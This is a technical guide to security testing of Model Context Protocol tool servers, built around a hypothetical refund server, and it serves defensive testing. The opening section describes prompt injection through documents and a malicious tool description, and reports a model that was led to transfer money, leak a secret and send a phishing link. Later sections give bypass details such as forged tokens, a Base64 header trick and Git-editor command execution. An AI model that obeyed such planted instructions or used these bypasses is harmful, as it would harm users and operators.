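Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. When red-teaming through an agent, the tester starts with text, such as a user's request or a document with hidden instructions, and watches which tools the agent calls. The *MCP Security Testing Guide* from Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, separates this from direct testing and describes two setups that involve a model. In the first, a user tries to misuse the server through a trusted assistant. In the second, the assistant is also connected to a malicious server. In the guide's example, that server has a tool whose description tells the model to call it after every payment and include the full customer details.

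Promptfoo's third setup sends tool calls directly to the server and covers authentication, authorization and input validation. The guide classifies this as "standard evaluation rather than red teaming" because the tester chooses the calls. With the same starting data, the same call should get the same answer every time, so a developer can fix a fault and repeat the test that found it. Liu ran all the scripted attacks twice and compared the responses and effects. Agents vary from run to run, and a failed attack through an agent could mean that the model declined, the session timed out or the server refused.

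Only a test with an agent shows which forbidden calls a model can be led to make. In Liu's tests without controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four of the attackers' goals: it transferred money, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With the two sets of controls in place, it attempted such calls again, and the controls blocked all 7 in one case and all 3 in the other. These numbers are too small to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. To get them, Liu recorded separately whether the planted text reached the model, whether the model attempted the call and whether the control blocked it. A tester who wants to learn about the server from an agent would have to do the same.

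Agent tests can also find harm that no permission table would prevent. A note on order A-1001 might contain hidden instructions for the assistant to refund 40.00. If a support agent at shop A is logged in, the refund call has a valid token, the right scope and a permitted amount, so the server should allow it. Liu found a related gap in which a caller allowed to read a sensitive note and write to a certain destination could copy the note there as ordinary text, and neither set of controls blocked either step.

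Agent tests also turn up wrongful refusals, because models phrase calls in ways a tester may not think of. Liu's controls denied 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack, mostly because of a date, a title or a channel name. In 13 sessions the model failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without controls, though results can differ between runs of the same model. A refund server could wrongly refuse a call if a model wrote an order number as "a-1001" and the server accepted only capitals.

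When an agent attempts a forbidden call that is missing from the permission table, the tester can add the call to the table and send it directly in later tests, without having to get a model to attempt it again.

### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether software follows a specification. MCP's official conformance framework connects to a running server as a client, sends requests and checks the responses against the specification, according to the security company Socket's catalogue entry, *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance*. Most of its server tests resemble functional tests, such as listing the tools and calling one. Others are negative tests, which require the server to reject a request that has headers that don't match its body, an unsupported protocol version or an unknown method.

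None of these tests covers the refund company's own rules, such as the shop check, because those rules are not in the specification.

New features enter the Model Context Protocol (MCP) through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. Under SEP-2484, a standards proposal that changes behaviour another program could observe cannot become final until it has a conformance test. The test comes with a file that lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal and gives either the check that covers it or the reason for leaving it out. The project introduced the rule because developers of MCP software kits had been working from the English text, and tests arrived later or not at all. When tests did arrive, they sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant kits disagreed. Test results also affect how the project rates the kits, since the top tier requires a pass rate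 of 100 percent and the next one 80 percent.

SEP-2484 does not apply to proposals that were already final, and it requires no security tests beyond those each proposal's own MUSTs call for. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, published with an MCP software kit, lists the requirements of 12 proposals as they stood in June 2026. Of 159 requirements, 79 had a check, 78 were excluded with a reason given, and 2 had a check planned. One excluded requirement is that servers must apply appropriate access controls to each tool, resource and prompt, which the list describes as "not testable via protocol messages".

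When a server rejects a token for lacking a scope, it should name the scopes the operation needs. The framework can't tell whether the server named the right ones, because the server's own message is the only source for that information. A tester without a permission table faces the same oracle problem.

In principle, a conformance suite could cover most of the refund server's nine calls without valid credentials, since the specification has detailed rules for tokens. In January, pcarleton (2026), a project member, proposed such tests, which would check that a server validates tokens and returns HTTP status 401 to a request without credentials. According to mcpkit's list, the official server tests still did not treat the server as a token-protected service in June.

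A tester who uses the framework also has to check which revision of the protocol it covers. In July 2026, the developers of Plain, a web framework, noted that tests for the 2026-07-28 revision existed only in alpha versions of the test framework. One of those versions produced the results in *Conformance evidence*, the test record of an MCP library for the Elixir programming language. On August 27, the library passed all 37 scored tests for the current revision. It failed 9 unscored tests, all for an optional extension it does not support, and the test framework still reported overall success. The record is labeled "reproducible evidence, not certification". If the refund company built its server on this library, the results would be a good reason to trust the message handling. But the company would write its own checks on shops, scopes and refund totals, and conformance tests of the library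 would not cover them.

### Wrongful refusals and missing checks in real servers

Developers' bug reports show which security faults come to light in practice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* covers the 200 repositories with the most fault-related discussions, out of 473 actively maintained ones on GitHub. It sorts 833 discussion threads, each confirmed as a runtime fault, into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. Faults in tools were the largest category, with 192 threads, followed by data and schemas with 147 and state and configuration with 143. Security faults were less common and fell into the subcategories of authentication, token validation and authorization.

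The main examples of authentication and token faults are wrongful refusals. In an Amazon Web Services project, requests failed because the authorization header was missing or had not been passed along properly. In zen-mcp-server, a mismatch in a token's contents stopped the server from handling requests. A paired allowed call would find faults like these. The token category also includes a missing check, where servers forward tokens to other services without verifying them. All the authorization faults are missing checks, which a functional suite would not detect.

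The counts can't show how common each kind of fault is. The researchers chose repositories with many reported faults to get a wide variety, and they collected the data in September 2025, before the current revision of the protocol. Public bug reports probably also overrepresent wrongful refusals, because a user whose request fails has a reason to complain, while one who sees too much may not notice or report it. The researchers add that companies may find security faults in private audits and never report them on GitHub.

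They also surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, of whom 55 percent had encountered authentication faults, 42 percent token validation faults and 40 percent authorization faults. Among the developers who had encountered authorization faults, 73 percent rated them major or critical, compared with 53 percent for authentication and 52 percent for token validation. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people, but by these ratings authorization faults were the most serious of the three, although slightly fewer developers had encountered them.

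## Calls without valid credentials

Three of the refund server's callers lack valid credentials, because they send no token, an expired token or a token for another server. Tokens can be faulty in other ways, and a server that detects one fault may miss another, so the table below lists eight tests. Each starts from the same paired allowed call, in which the administrator looks up order A-1001 with `find_order`. The tests use a lookup because a server that wrongly accepts one reveals only a test order and pays out no money.

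| Test | What changes from the allowed call | Check it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| No token | The request has no `Authorization` header | Whether the server demands credentials at all |
| Malformed token | A meaningless string replaces the token | How the server handles text it can't read as a token |
| Expired token | The token's expiry time has passed | Expiry |
| Revoked token | The authorization server has withdrawn the token | Current status |
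| Bad signature | One character of the signature differs | Signature |
| Token from another issuer | The token names a different issuer | Issuer |
| Token for another server | The token names a different audience | Audience |
| Token in the web address | The token moves from the header to the address | Where the server accepts tokens |

### Making the bad tokens

MCP takes most of its token rules from OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard that lets users give an application limited access without handing over a password. The MCP specification cites draft 13, and the latest version, draft 16, dates from September 2026. In it, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, distinguish two kinds of token. A reference token means nothing by itself, so the tool server has to look it up or ask the authorization server about it. A self-encoded token carries its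 own information, usually in a signed format called JSON Web Token (JWT). Decoded, the main part of the administrator's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://refunds.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "administrator-shop-a",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write customers:export",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience, `sub` the user and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs this text with a private key, and the refund server checks the signature with the matching public key.

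Editing a valid token can produce a false pass because the edit breaks the signature. If a tester changed `exp` to an earlier time, a server that verifies signatures but doesn't check `exp` would still refuse the call, and the tester would record a pass for a check that doesn't exist. Editing `iss` or `aud` causes the same problem. The tester therefore needs a test authorization server, or a test signing key that the refund server trusts, to produce tokens that have one fault and a valid signature.

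The server's reply may not show whether a test's token was rejected or missing. According to Model Context Protocol, servers built with the official Python kit send the same response in both cases. The kit's in-memory test client bypasses the HTTP layer and all token checks, so these tests have to go over HTTP.

### From no token to a forged one

Every HTTP request must carry its own token, so the tester can make the allowed call and then repeat it without the token on the same connection. This also catches a server that accepts the second call because the first one had a token. Authorization is optional in MCP, so the owner's permission table, not the protocol, determines whether the server should refuse the call. One address should answer without a token because it holds the metadata document that new clients use to find the authorization server. A tester who scans every address might mistake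 this for a leak.

For the malformed token, the tester can send `not-a-token`, half of a valid token, or the word `Bearer` with nothing after it. These strings test error handling, because faulty code may catch a decoding error and then continue processing the request. The server should accept a valid token after lowercase `bearer`, because OAuth treats that word as case-insensitive.

The easiest way to produce an expired token is to wait. The tester obtains a token that lasts one minute, makes the allowed call, and repeats the request after the token expires. Many programs tolerate small differences between clocks and may accept a token shortly after it expires, so it's worth waiting several minutes. OAuth requires the server to check expiry, and the Model Context Protocol requires it to answer invalid or expired tokens with HTTP status 401.

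A revoked token is one that the authorization server has withdrawn before it expires, for example because an employee has left. The tester makes the allowed call, revokes the token and repeats the call. If the refund server checks each token with the authorization server, it should refuse the repeated call at once. But revocation doesn't change a self-encoded token, so a server that checks only the signature and `exp` will accept it until it expires.

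The MCP authorization rules mention invalid and expired tokens but not revoked ones, while Hardt and colleagues include revoked tokens among those a server should reject as invalid. The owner has to decide how long a revoked token may keep working. If the limit is five minutes, the tester repeats the call five minutes after the token is revoked and expects a refusal. Short-lived tokens, which the specification recommends, reduce the damage if the server never checks for revocation.

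The bad-signature test shows whether callers can write their own tokens. If the refund server did not check signatures, the reader at shop A could add `customers:export` to a token and export the customer list. The tester changes one character near the middle of the signature rather than the last one, because some of the last character's bits may carry no data and a decoder could read the altered signature as the original. A useful variant is an unsigned token whose header gives the signing algorithm as `none`. Reference tokens have no signature, so changing a character in one only produces another malformed token.

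The realistic attack on the issuer check is a token from a second authorization server, but that token may not reach the check. The second server signs with its own key, so a refund server that trusts only one key would refuse the token because of its signature. To test the issuer check alone, the tester changes only `iss` and signs the token with the trusted key. This check matters where a login service signs tokens for many customer organisations with the same key. The MCP specification requires a tool server to accept only tokens that are valid for its own resources, and requires clients to send it only tokens from its own authorization server. The July 2026 revision added another check on `iss`, but clients perform that one during login.

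A server's issuer check may work only some of the time. Google's MCP Toolbox, an open-source server that connects AI applications to databases, queried the authorization server about each reference token and compared the issuer in the reply with the expected one. If the reply omitted the issuer, which the standard permits, the program skipped the comparison and accepted tokens from unintended login services, according to GitLab's advisory database. OSV's *CVE-2026-11718* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Testing with a token from the wrong issuer would not have exposed the flaw if the reply named that issuer, so the tester also needs a case in which the reply omits it.

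### Tokens for another server

To test the audience check, the tester asks the test authorization server for a token for the lunch-ordering service and sends it to the refund server. MCP clients must name the server they want to use in the `resource` field, so the tester changes that field and keeps the same user, scopes and lifetime. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the refund server to refuse the token before it processes the request.

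Suppose the administrator at shop A orders lunch through an AI assistant. The lunch service receives the administrator's token with each request, and anyone who runs that service or breaks into it can copy the token and send it to the refund server. The token's signature, issuer and expiry time are valid, so only its audience shows that the administrator granted it for the lunch service. Without an audience check, scopes might still stop the call, since a lunch token would normally lack `customers:export`. They would not stop it if the two services shared general scope names such as `read`.

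Developers can easily leave out the audience check. The official Python kit has one, but it is off by default. The kit warns about this, and version 3.0 will turn the check on by default. Some login services also use their own identifiers for audiences instead of web addresses, so developers who use those services have to write the comparison themselves.

The audience also has to identify a single server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a flaw in the MCP Registry, a catalogue in which developers publish tool servers. Every deployment of the registry software expected the same audience, `mcp-registry`, so a token obtained at one deployment worked at the others until version 1.7.6 fixed this. The refund company could make the same mistake with its test and live servers, so the tester should also try each server's token on the other. GCVE's *GHSA-5h2m-4q8j-pqpj* describes a related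 flaw in FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP servers. FastMCP issued tokens that contained nothing about the server the client had asked for, so no server could properly check whether a token was meant for it.

A related fault is token passthrough, in which a server accepts a client's token without checking that the token was issued for it, then forwards the token to another service. The specification forbids this, even if forwarding the caller's token looks like the simplest way to give the refund server credentials for the payment service. The refund server must instead use a separate token from the payment service's own authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the payment service may assume that the refund server has already checked a forwarded token, and the payment service's logs may show the wrong identity. Callers may also be able to use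 their tokens at the payment service directly. A support agent who did so would bypass the refund server's limit of 200.00 and its shop check.

A refused call can't show whether a server forwards tokens, because it might check each token's audience correctly and still forward the tokens it accepts. The tester replaces the payment service with a stand-in that records what it receives, makes an allowed refund of 40.00, and compares the recorded token with the one in the original request. If they match, the server fails the test, even though the refund went through.

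### Tokens in the web address

In the last of the eight tests, the tester removes the `Authorization` header and adds the same valid token to the end of the server's address, as in `/mcp?access_token=eyJhbGciOi...`. Addresses often end up in server logs and browser histories, where other people may read them. The MCP specification forbids clients from putting tokens in the address, and OAuth requires servers to ignore any they find there. The refund server should therefore treat the request as if it had no token.

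The tester has to remove the header, because a server that correctly ignores a token in the address would otherwise accept the one in the header. The test may write a working token into several logs, so the tester should use one that is valid only on the test system and revoke it afterwards.

### When the token service is unavailable

A server that uses reference tokens depends on another service to check them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard query that the server sends to the authorization server to check whether a token is active and get other information about it. In the fail-closed test, the tester cuts the connection between the two servers and repeats the administrator's allowed call with a valid token. The refund server can't check the token, so it must refuse the call rather than fail open by allowing it.

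The MCP authorization rules require servers to validate a token before processing the request. A server that gets no answer from the service that checks tokens hasn't done this, so it should refuse the call. The rules contain no separate instruction for such an outage. The same call should succeed once the connection is back, which would show that the outage caused the refusal.

The tester should also try partial failures. The authorization server might respond too slowly, return an error page or send an incomplete reply, and a developer may have handled only some of these cases. OSV's *CVE-2026-11717* (2026) describes a second flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, also rated 9.3, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.3.0. The program rejected a token if the reply contained `active: false`, but accepted it if the mandatory `active` field was missing. The tester can send each kind of faulty reply from a stand-in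 for the authorization server.

Servers that check self-encoded tokens need a slightly different test. They usually store the authorization server's public keys for a while, so they can still check signatures during an outage and are right to accept a valid token. To test them without stored keys, the tester has to restart the tool server while it is cut off from the authorization server, then make the call.

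If the server fails closed, staff can't issue refunds while the login service is down. The owner may let the server reuse the login service's recent positive answers for a few minutes. A revoked token would then also keep working for that long, so the owner should choose a period acceptable for both outages and revocations.

### Listing tools without a token

A caller without a token can also send `tools/list`. The request moves no money, but a list of tools shows an attacker what to try. A server may tailor the list to the caller, so it could return an empty list or only its public tools instead of refusing. Every tool on the refund server requires a scope, so the tester can accept a refusal or an empty list and should treat any listed tool as a failure.

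Listing and calling may run through different code, so a refusal of one doesn't replace a test of the other.

A request sent through a gateway might return the tools even though the server would have refused it, because the gateway may have stored a copy of the list. The response to `tools/list` has a field called `cacheScope`, which is either `public` or `private`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a gateway may store a public list and give it to any user, even if the server sent it only to a caller with a valid token. The tester should therefore send the request straight to the server and then check the `cacheScope` value in the administrator's list. If the refund server varies its list by caller, the value should be `private` on every page. The field only controls caching, and the specification forbids servers to rely on it for access control.

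### Authentication on real servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) surveyed servers on the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. They checked a random 100 of those by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

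Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233, or 40.55 percent, exposed their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 used fixed tokens or keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55 percent is not the share of servers that leaked private data. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Its operators had meant it for internal use, and they could have found the problem by making a single call without a token.

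The researchers then examined how OAuth servers issue tokens. To get a token, a client registers with the authorization server and supplies a return address. The user logs in and approves the request in a browser, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. A protection called PKCE ties the exchange to a secret held by the client that started the login, so a stolen code is useless by itself. A value called `state` links the end of a login to its beginning. Many MCP servers also send the user to log in to a second service.

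Zhou and colleagues looked for nine types of flaw in this process on 119 servers and found at least one on every server.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Blind trust in clients | The authorization server accepts the ID of a client that never registered | 12 |
| Inconsistent layers | PKCE protects the first login but not the one at the second service | 12 |
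| Nested context pollution | An attacker can alter a return address stored inside `state` | 7 |
| PKCE downgrade | Clients can leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | The login page doesn't show users where the code will go | 72 |
| Open redirect | The authorization server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Weak state | The `state` value is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 |
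| Code replay | The same code works more than once | 6 |

These counts add up to 335, although the researchers give the total as 325.

The percentages apply only to an unusual group of servers. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, the researchers kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets clients register automatically, because manual registration would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 573 they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The 573 included 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been more carefully run than the rest.

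The remaining 119 are about 5 percent of the OAuth servers, and all of them offered dynamic registration, the feature with the most common flaw. That flaw affected 95.8 percent of the 119, but it must be much less common among OAuth servers in general, since more than half didn't advertise dynamic registration. The 387 duplicates also suggest that the survey of 7,973 servers included some deployments more than once.

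The tests combined passive checks, which only read the traffic of a normal login, with altered requests, such as one with a different return address. A person checked the consent page by looking at the screen. The researchers used their own accounts and didn't take over anyone else's. Their software raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 (about 86 percent) by hand, and they found one flaw that it had missed. The software was much less accurate for some flaws. For example, only 12 of its 30 alerts about unregistered clients were correct.

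In 43 of the 54 false alarms, the software had stopped following a chain of redirects after five steps and never reached the check that would have refused the request. The other 11 came from unrelated logins in the recorded traffic. The single miss is little indication of how many flaws remain undetected, because the researchers had no independent list to compare against.

Zhou and colleagues obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of security flaws for their findings. Seven concerned open registration, and none of the nine flaws is in a tool server's check of a token that arrives with a call. In an attack on open registration, the attacker registers a client with their own return address and persuades a user to follow a login link. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token with the right issuer, audience, signature and expiry time. The refund server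 could pass all eight token tests and the fail-closed test and still accept that token, because nothing in it is wrong.

Finding such flaws requires testing the authorization server separately. The tester tries to register a client with a foreign return address, log in without PKCE, change the return address during a login and use an authorization code twice. If another company runs the login service, the tester needs its permission first. According to Model Context Protocol, the 2026-07-28 revision deprecated dynamic registration in favour of a method in which a client's ID is the web address of a document describing it. The old method remains available for compatibility, so the tester should check whether the authorization server still accepts registrations from anyone, even if the company's own clients no longer register this way.

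## Calls beyond the caller's permissions

A valid token identifies the caller, but the refund server must still check what that caller may do. Nine of the 24 refusal tests cover this check. In three, the token lacks the scope for the tool. In the other six, the token has the right scope, but the record belongs to shop B.

### Tools outside the caller's scopes

In the three scope tests, the reader tries to refund order A-1001, and the reader and the support agent each try to export shop A's customers. The tester pairs each attempt with the same request from a caller who has the required scope. For example, the support agent refunds 40.00 on A-1001, and the reader then sends an identical body with the reader's own token. The tester should get that token through a normal login, since a handmade one might differ in more than its scopes.

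Some companies arrange scopes in a hierarchy, where a broad scope includes narrower ones, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to account for this. If the refund company added a `refunds:admin` scope that included `refunds:write`, the server should accept it for calls to `issue_refund`. A tester who expected a refusal would report a fault that doesn't exist, so the hierarchy belongs in the permission table.

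A server with a careless scope check can also allow too much. If it searches the token's text for `customers:export`, it will find a match inside `customers:export_summary` and allow a full export. When another scope's name starts the same way as the required one, calling with a token that has only that other scope is an easy extra test.

### Another shop's records

Suppose the refund server checks scopes correctly and checks nothing else about permissions. It would handle the nine calls like this:

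| Caller | Call | Scope in the token? | Server's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | `issue_refund`, A-1001 | no | refuse | refuse |
| Reader | `export_customers`, shop A | no | refuse | refuse |
| Support agent | `export_customers`, shop A | no | refuse | refuse |
| Reader | `find_order`, B-2001 | yes | allow | refuse |
| Support agent | `find_order`, B-2001 | yes | allow | refuse |
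| Administrator | `find_order`, B-2001 | yes | allow | refuse |
| Support agent | `issue_refund`, B-2001 | yes | allow | refuse |
| Administrator | `issue_refund`, B-2001 | yes | allow | refuse |
| Administrator | `export_customers`, shop B | yes | allow | refuse |

The server passes the three scope tests and fails all six tests against shop B. Staff at shop A could read shop B's order, refund 80.00 of its money and take its customer list. The server treats the scopes in a token as sufficient and has no authorization logic of its own, which Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists as a common mistake.

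The company could try to solve the problem with scopes alone by putting the shop in the scope name, as in `orders:read:shop-a`. The protocol permits this because a server may work out the required scopes from a request's arguments. But the server would have to look up which shop owns order B-2001 to know which scope the order requires, and that lookup is already most of a shop check. A company with 500 shops would also need 1,500 scope names for the three tools.

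The caller of `export_customers` supplies a shop identifier. If the server only checks that the customer list belongs to that shop, a request for shop B's list always passes, because the check compares shop B with itself and not with the shops the caller may access. The administrator's call for shop B's list would expose this mistake.

The tester also needs proof that shop B's records exist. If nobody created order B-2001, a server without a shop check would still return an error, and the tester would wrongly record up to six passes. None of the six callers works at shop B, so the tester needs either a seventh caller who can successfully look up B-2001 or confirmation from the database that the order exists.

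Permission checks are often missing on secondary records, such as saved earlier versions, rather than on the main ones. *CVE-2026-54052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in n8n-MCP, a server for the workflow automation tool n8n. When several customers shared one installation, a customer could read and delete the saved earlier versions of another customer's workflows, including authorization headers. Testing only the current workflows would not have revealed the flaw, which version 2.56.1 fixed.

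On the refund server, the equivalents would be a receipt, a refund history or an old export file. Each kind of record that a tool can return or change needs its own test against shop B.

*CVE-2026-5382* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a milder case in which MCP functions in the runZero platform could expose records outside the authorised organisation. The entry rates the severity 3.0 out of 10, partly because an attacker already needed high privileges.

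### Scopes on Apollo's server

Apollo, a company that makes software for the data query language GraphQL, has published an audit of its own MCP server, which turns GraphQL operations into tools. The audit, *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026), compares version 1.17.0 with OWASP's list of ten MCP risks.

The server checks every authenticated request against one list of scopes, so any token that satisfies the list can call any tool. If the refund company used this server and put `orders:read` on the list, the reader could issue refunds and export customers, and all three scope tests would fail. With `customers:export` on the list instead, those tests would pass, but the server would refuse every call from the reader and the support agent. That includes five of the eight calls that should be allowed: the reader's lookup, and the support agent's lookup and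 three refunds.

A second setting, `required_scopes`, solves this by naming scopes for individual operations. It is optional, and someone has to maintain it by hand under each operation's name, so a new or renamed operation would presumably have no entry until that person added one. The server can load changed operations while it runs, and an edit to a collection of operations takes effect within a minute. After each change, a script should therefore compare the `tools/list` results with `required_scopes` and flag every tool without an entry.

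Neither setting refers to shops. The GraphQL service behind the server would have to check the shop, and it needs the caller's identity to do so. By default, Apollo's server forwards the caller's token to that service, which the MCP specification forbids. An operator can turn forwarding off, but the service then no longer receives the caller's identity, because Apollo has not yet built the token exchange that would replace forwarding. The tester should rerun all six shop B tests after anyone changes the forwarding setting.

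Apollo wrote both the server and the audit, so it had a reason to present the server well, but the audit is fairly unflattering. Lawrence concludes that the server's design alone closes one of the ten risks and that the other nine depend on configuration or on other systems. The claims link to the source code, so outsiders can check them. The audit can't show how a particular company has configured its copy, and the refund company would learn that only by making the calls.

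### Tools missing from the caller's list

Leaving `issue_refund` off the reader's list keeps a well-behaved model from choosing it, but the reader can still call it by name.

Some developers have treated hiding a tool as if it blocked access to it. The program mcp-server-kubernetes lets AI systems operate Kubernetes, a platform for running software across many machines. Its documentation described three settings, including a read-only mode, as access controls. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the settings removed tools from `tools/list` but had no effect on `tools/call`, so anyone who knew a tool's name could still call it. Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw.

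To test such a setting, the tester switches it on, confirms that the tool has disappeared from the list, and calls the tool by name. The tester then switches the setting off and repeats the call, which should succeed. An administrator should make both calls, so that a missing scope can't cause the refusal.

If a tool is hidden from everyone, the tester cannot pair the refused call with the same call from an allowed caller. For example, the source code might contain a leftover tool named `debug_reset_order`. The server should refuse every caller, including the administrator. To confirm that the name and arguments are right, the tester can call the tool on a copy of the server with debugging enabled.

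### Headers that name a different tool

The server must reject a request whose headers and body name different tools, because a gateway may decide by the headers alone. Suppose the company's gateway blocks `export_customers` outside office hours, a rule the refund server doesn't have. An administrator could send this request at midnight:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: refunds.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
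Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "export_customers",
    "arguments": { "shop": "A" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
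    }
  }
}
```

The gateway reads `find_order` in the header and lets the request through. If the server reads only the body, it exports the customer list. SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these headers, gives similar examples in which a client sends false headers to get around rate limits or send work to a less secure region.

The tester sends a request directly to the server with `export_customers` in the body and a different tool name in the header. The request uses the administrator's token because the scope check would refuse the export with the reader's token, and the tester couldn't tell whether the server compares the header with the body. The paired allowed call is the same request with `export_customers` in both places. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to answer the mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. A script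 based on the original proposal would expect the wrong code, -32001.

Some faults appear only when the request passes through the gateway. A client can write a header value in Base64, which encodes data as plain letters and digits, and the server must decode it before comparing it with the body. In this form, `export_customers` becomes `=?base64?ZXhwb3J0X2N1c3RvbWVycw==?=`. A gateway that looks only for the plain name would let it pass, and the server would then decode the header, find that it matches the body and run the export. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them too.

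The caller might also claim to use an older version of the protocol. Older versions had no `Mcp-Name` header, so a server that still supports them may not check that the header matches the body. The specification recommends that a gateway that relies on the headers reject requests that claim an older version. The tester can check for this rejection by sending the midnight request with `2025-11-25` as the version in both the header and the body.

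A header that matches the request body doesn't give the caller any permission. If the refund server had clients copy the shop identifier into a header, an administrator at shop A could write shop B in both the header and the body, and the server would still have to refuse the call. SEP-2243 requires a separate check of such values against the user's permissions.

### Lookups that write

The reader at shop A may only look up orders. Suppose a developer makes `find_order` retry any refund stuck as pending. A lookup by the reader could then pay out money, and the permission table would still allow the call.

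The tester leaves a refund of 40.00 pending on a test order, has the reader look up the order, and compares the order and the payment service's records before and after. The lookup should succeed without paying the refund. A script that counts only refusals would miss a lookup that pays it, because the call itself is allowed and only the side effect is forbidden. The owner also has to say which side effects are acceptable, since nearly every lookup writes something, if only a log entry.

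General-purpose tools make it harder to limit what a caller can do. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* describes a server that runs commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server puts `git` in front of whatever the caller supplies, but this doesn't limit the caller to Git. Git lets users set the editor it opens, and a caller can set it to any command, so a caller with permission to run Git can run anything.

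Apollo's server has a tool of this kind, `execute`, which runs operations that the caller writes. By default it can't run mutations, GraphQL's term for operations that change data, but an operator can change that setting. If the operator allows all mutations, anyone whose token permits calls to `execute` can make any change the schema accepts, unless the service behind the server rejects it. The test is to send a mutation through `execute` as a caller who should have read-only access.

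### Someone else's handle

Handles, the identifiers for things a server keeps between calls, need ownership checks like any other record. Suppose the refund company splits its export into two steps. `export_customers` prepares the file and returns the handle `exp_7Qm2xK`, and a new tool, `get_export`, returns the file for that handle. The file lists shop A's customers, so the server must check that the caller is allowed to see them.

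The administrator at shop A starts an export, and an administrator at shop B then calls `get_export` with the same handle. The test uses shop B's administrator because that caller has every scope, so only the ownership of the handle should cause a refusal. The owner decides whether a second administrator at shop A may fetch the file.

The tester should copy the real handle into the second request. A guessed handle would fail against any server that generates handles at random, so the refusal would not show whether the server checks ownership.

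Other people can also get a handle without guessing it. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, Alexander (2026) expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other AI agents. He compares them to Google document identifiers, which appear in web addresses and browser histories. Google controls access through each document's permissions, so the identifier doesn't have to stay secret.

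The specification's statement that a handle gives no right of access is only guidance. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is stricter. It forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing the data under both the user's identity and the handle. A server that doesn't authenticate callers can't store data this way, so anyone with the handle can access the data. On such a server, the tester can only check that handles are random and expire. If three exports in a row return `exp_101`, `exp_102` and `exp_103`, the server fails.

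A random handle gives no protection if the server reveals it to other callers. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* describes this flaw in versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1 of the official Python kit for MCP. The kit had an experimental feature for long-running tasks, and its default code didn't check who had created a task. Any client could list all tasks, read their results and cancel them. Tests therefore need to cover everything a caller can do with handles, including listing them.

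Servers that still support older clients may also have sessions, which can fail in the same way. Checkmarx, a software security company, describes a flaw in which a client with its own valid token could insert messages into someone else's session if it knew the session's identifier. The tester can check for this by sending the reader's token with the administrator's session identifier. A server that supports only the current revision should ignore the identifier and treat the caller as the reader.

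### A permission withdrawn between two calls

A support agent might refund 0.01 on order A-1002 in the morning and move to another team at noon. To test this case, the tester makes the allowed refund, withdraws the agent's permission, and repeats the request with the same token. Whether the server refuses the repeated request depends on where the company records the permission.

If the server looks up the agent's shop or role in the staff records on every call, it should refuse the refunds as soon as those records change. If it relies on scopes in a self-encoded token, the refunds continue until the token expires. The owner's time limit for revoked tokens should cover this case too. The tester needs separate tests for the scope and the shop, because the server may get them from different places.

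The repeated call can happen without bad intent. Clients may store the list of tools for as long as the server suggests, and the Model Context Protocol's example is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. During that time, the assistant may still offer `issue_refund` to the model after the agent has lost the permission. Tests should also cover work in progress. If an administrator starts an export and then loses `customers:export`, the server should refuse to hand over the file.

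### Two callers in sequence

A server may check permissions correctly for one caller and then apply the result to the next caller. In the simplest case, it logs in to another service once and uses that login for everybody. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a study from March 2026, calls this caller identity confusion. Its examples include servers for the messaging service Slack that authenticate once, when they start, with a powerful token. Anyone who can reach such a server can read and post messages under the token's account.

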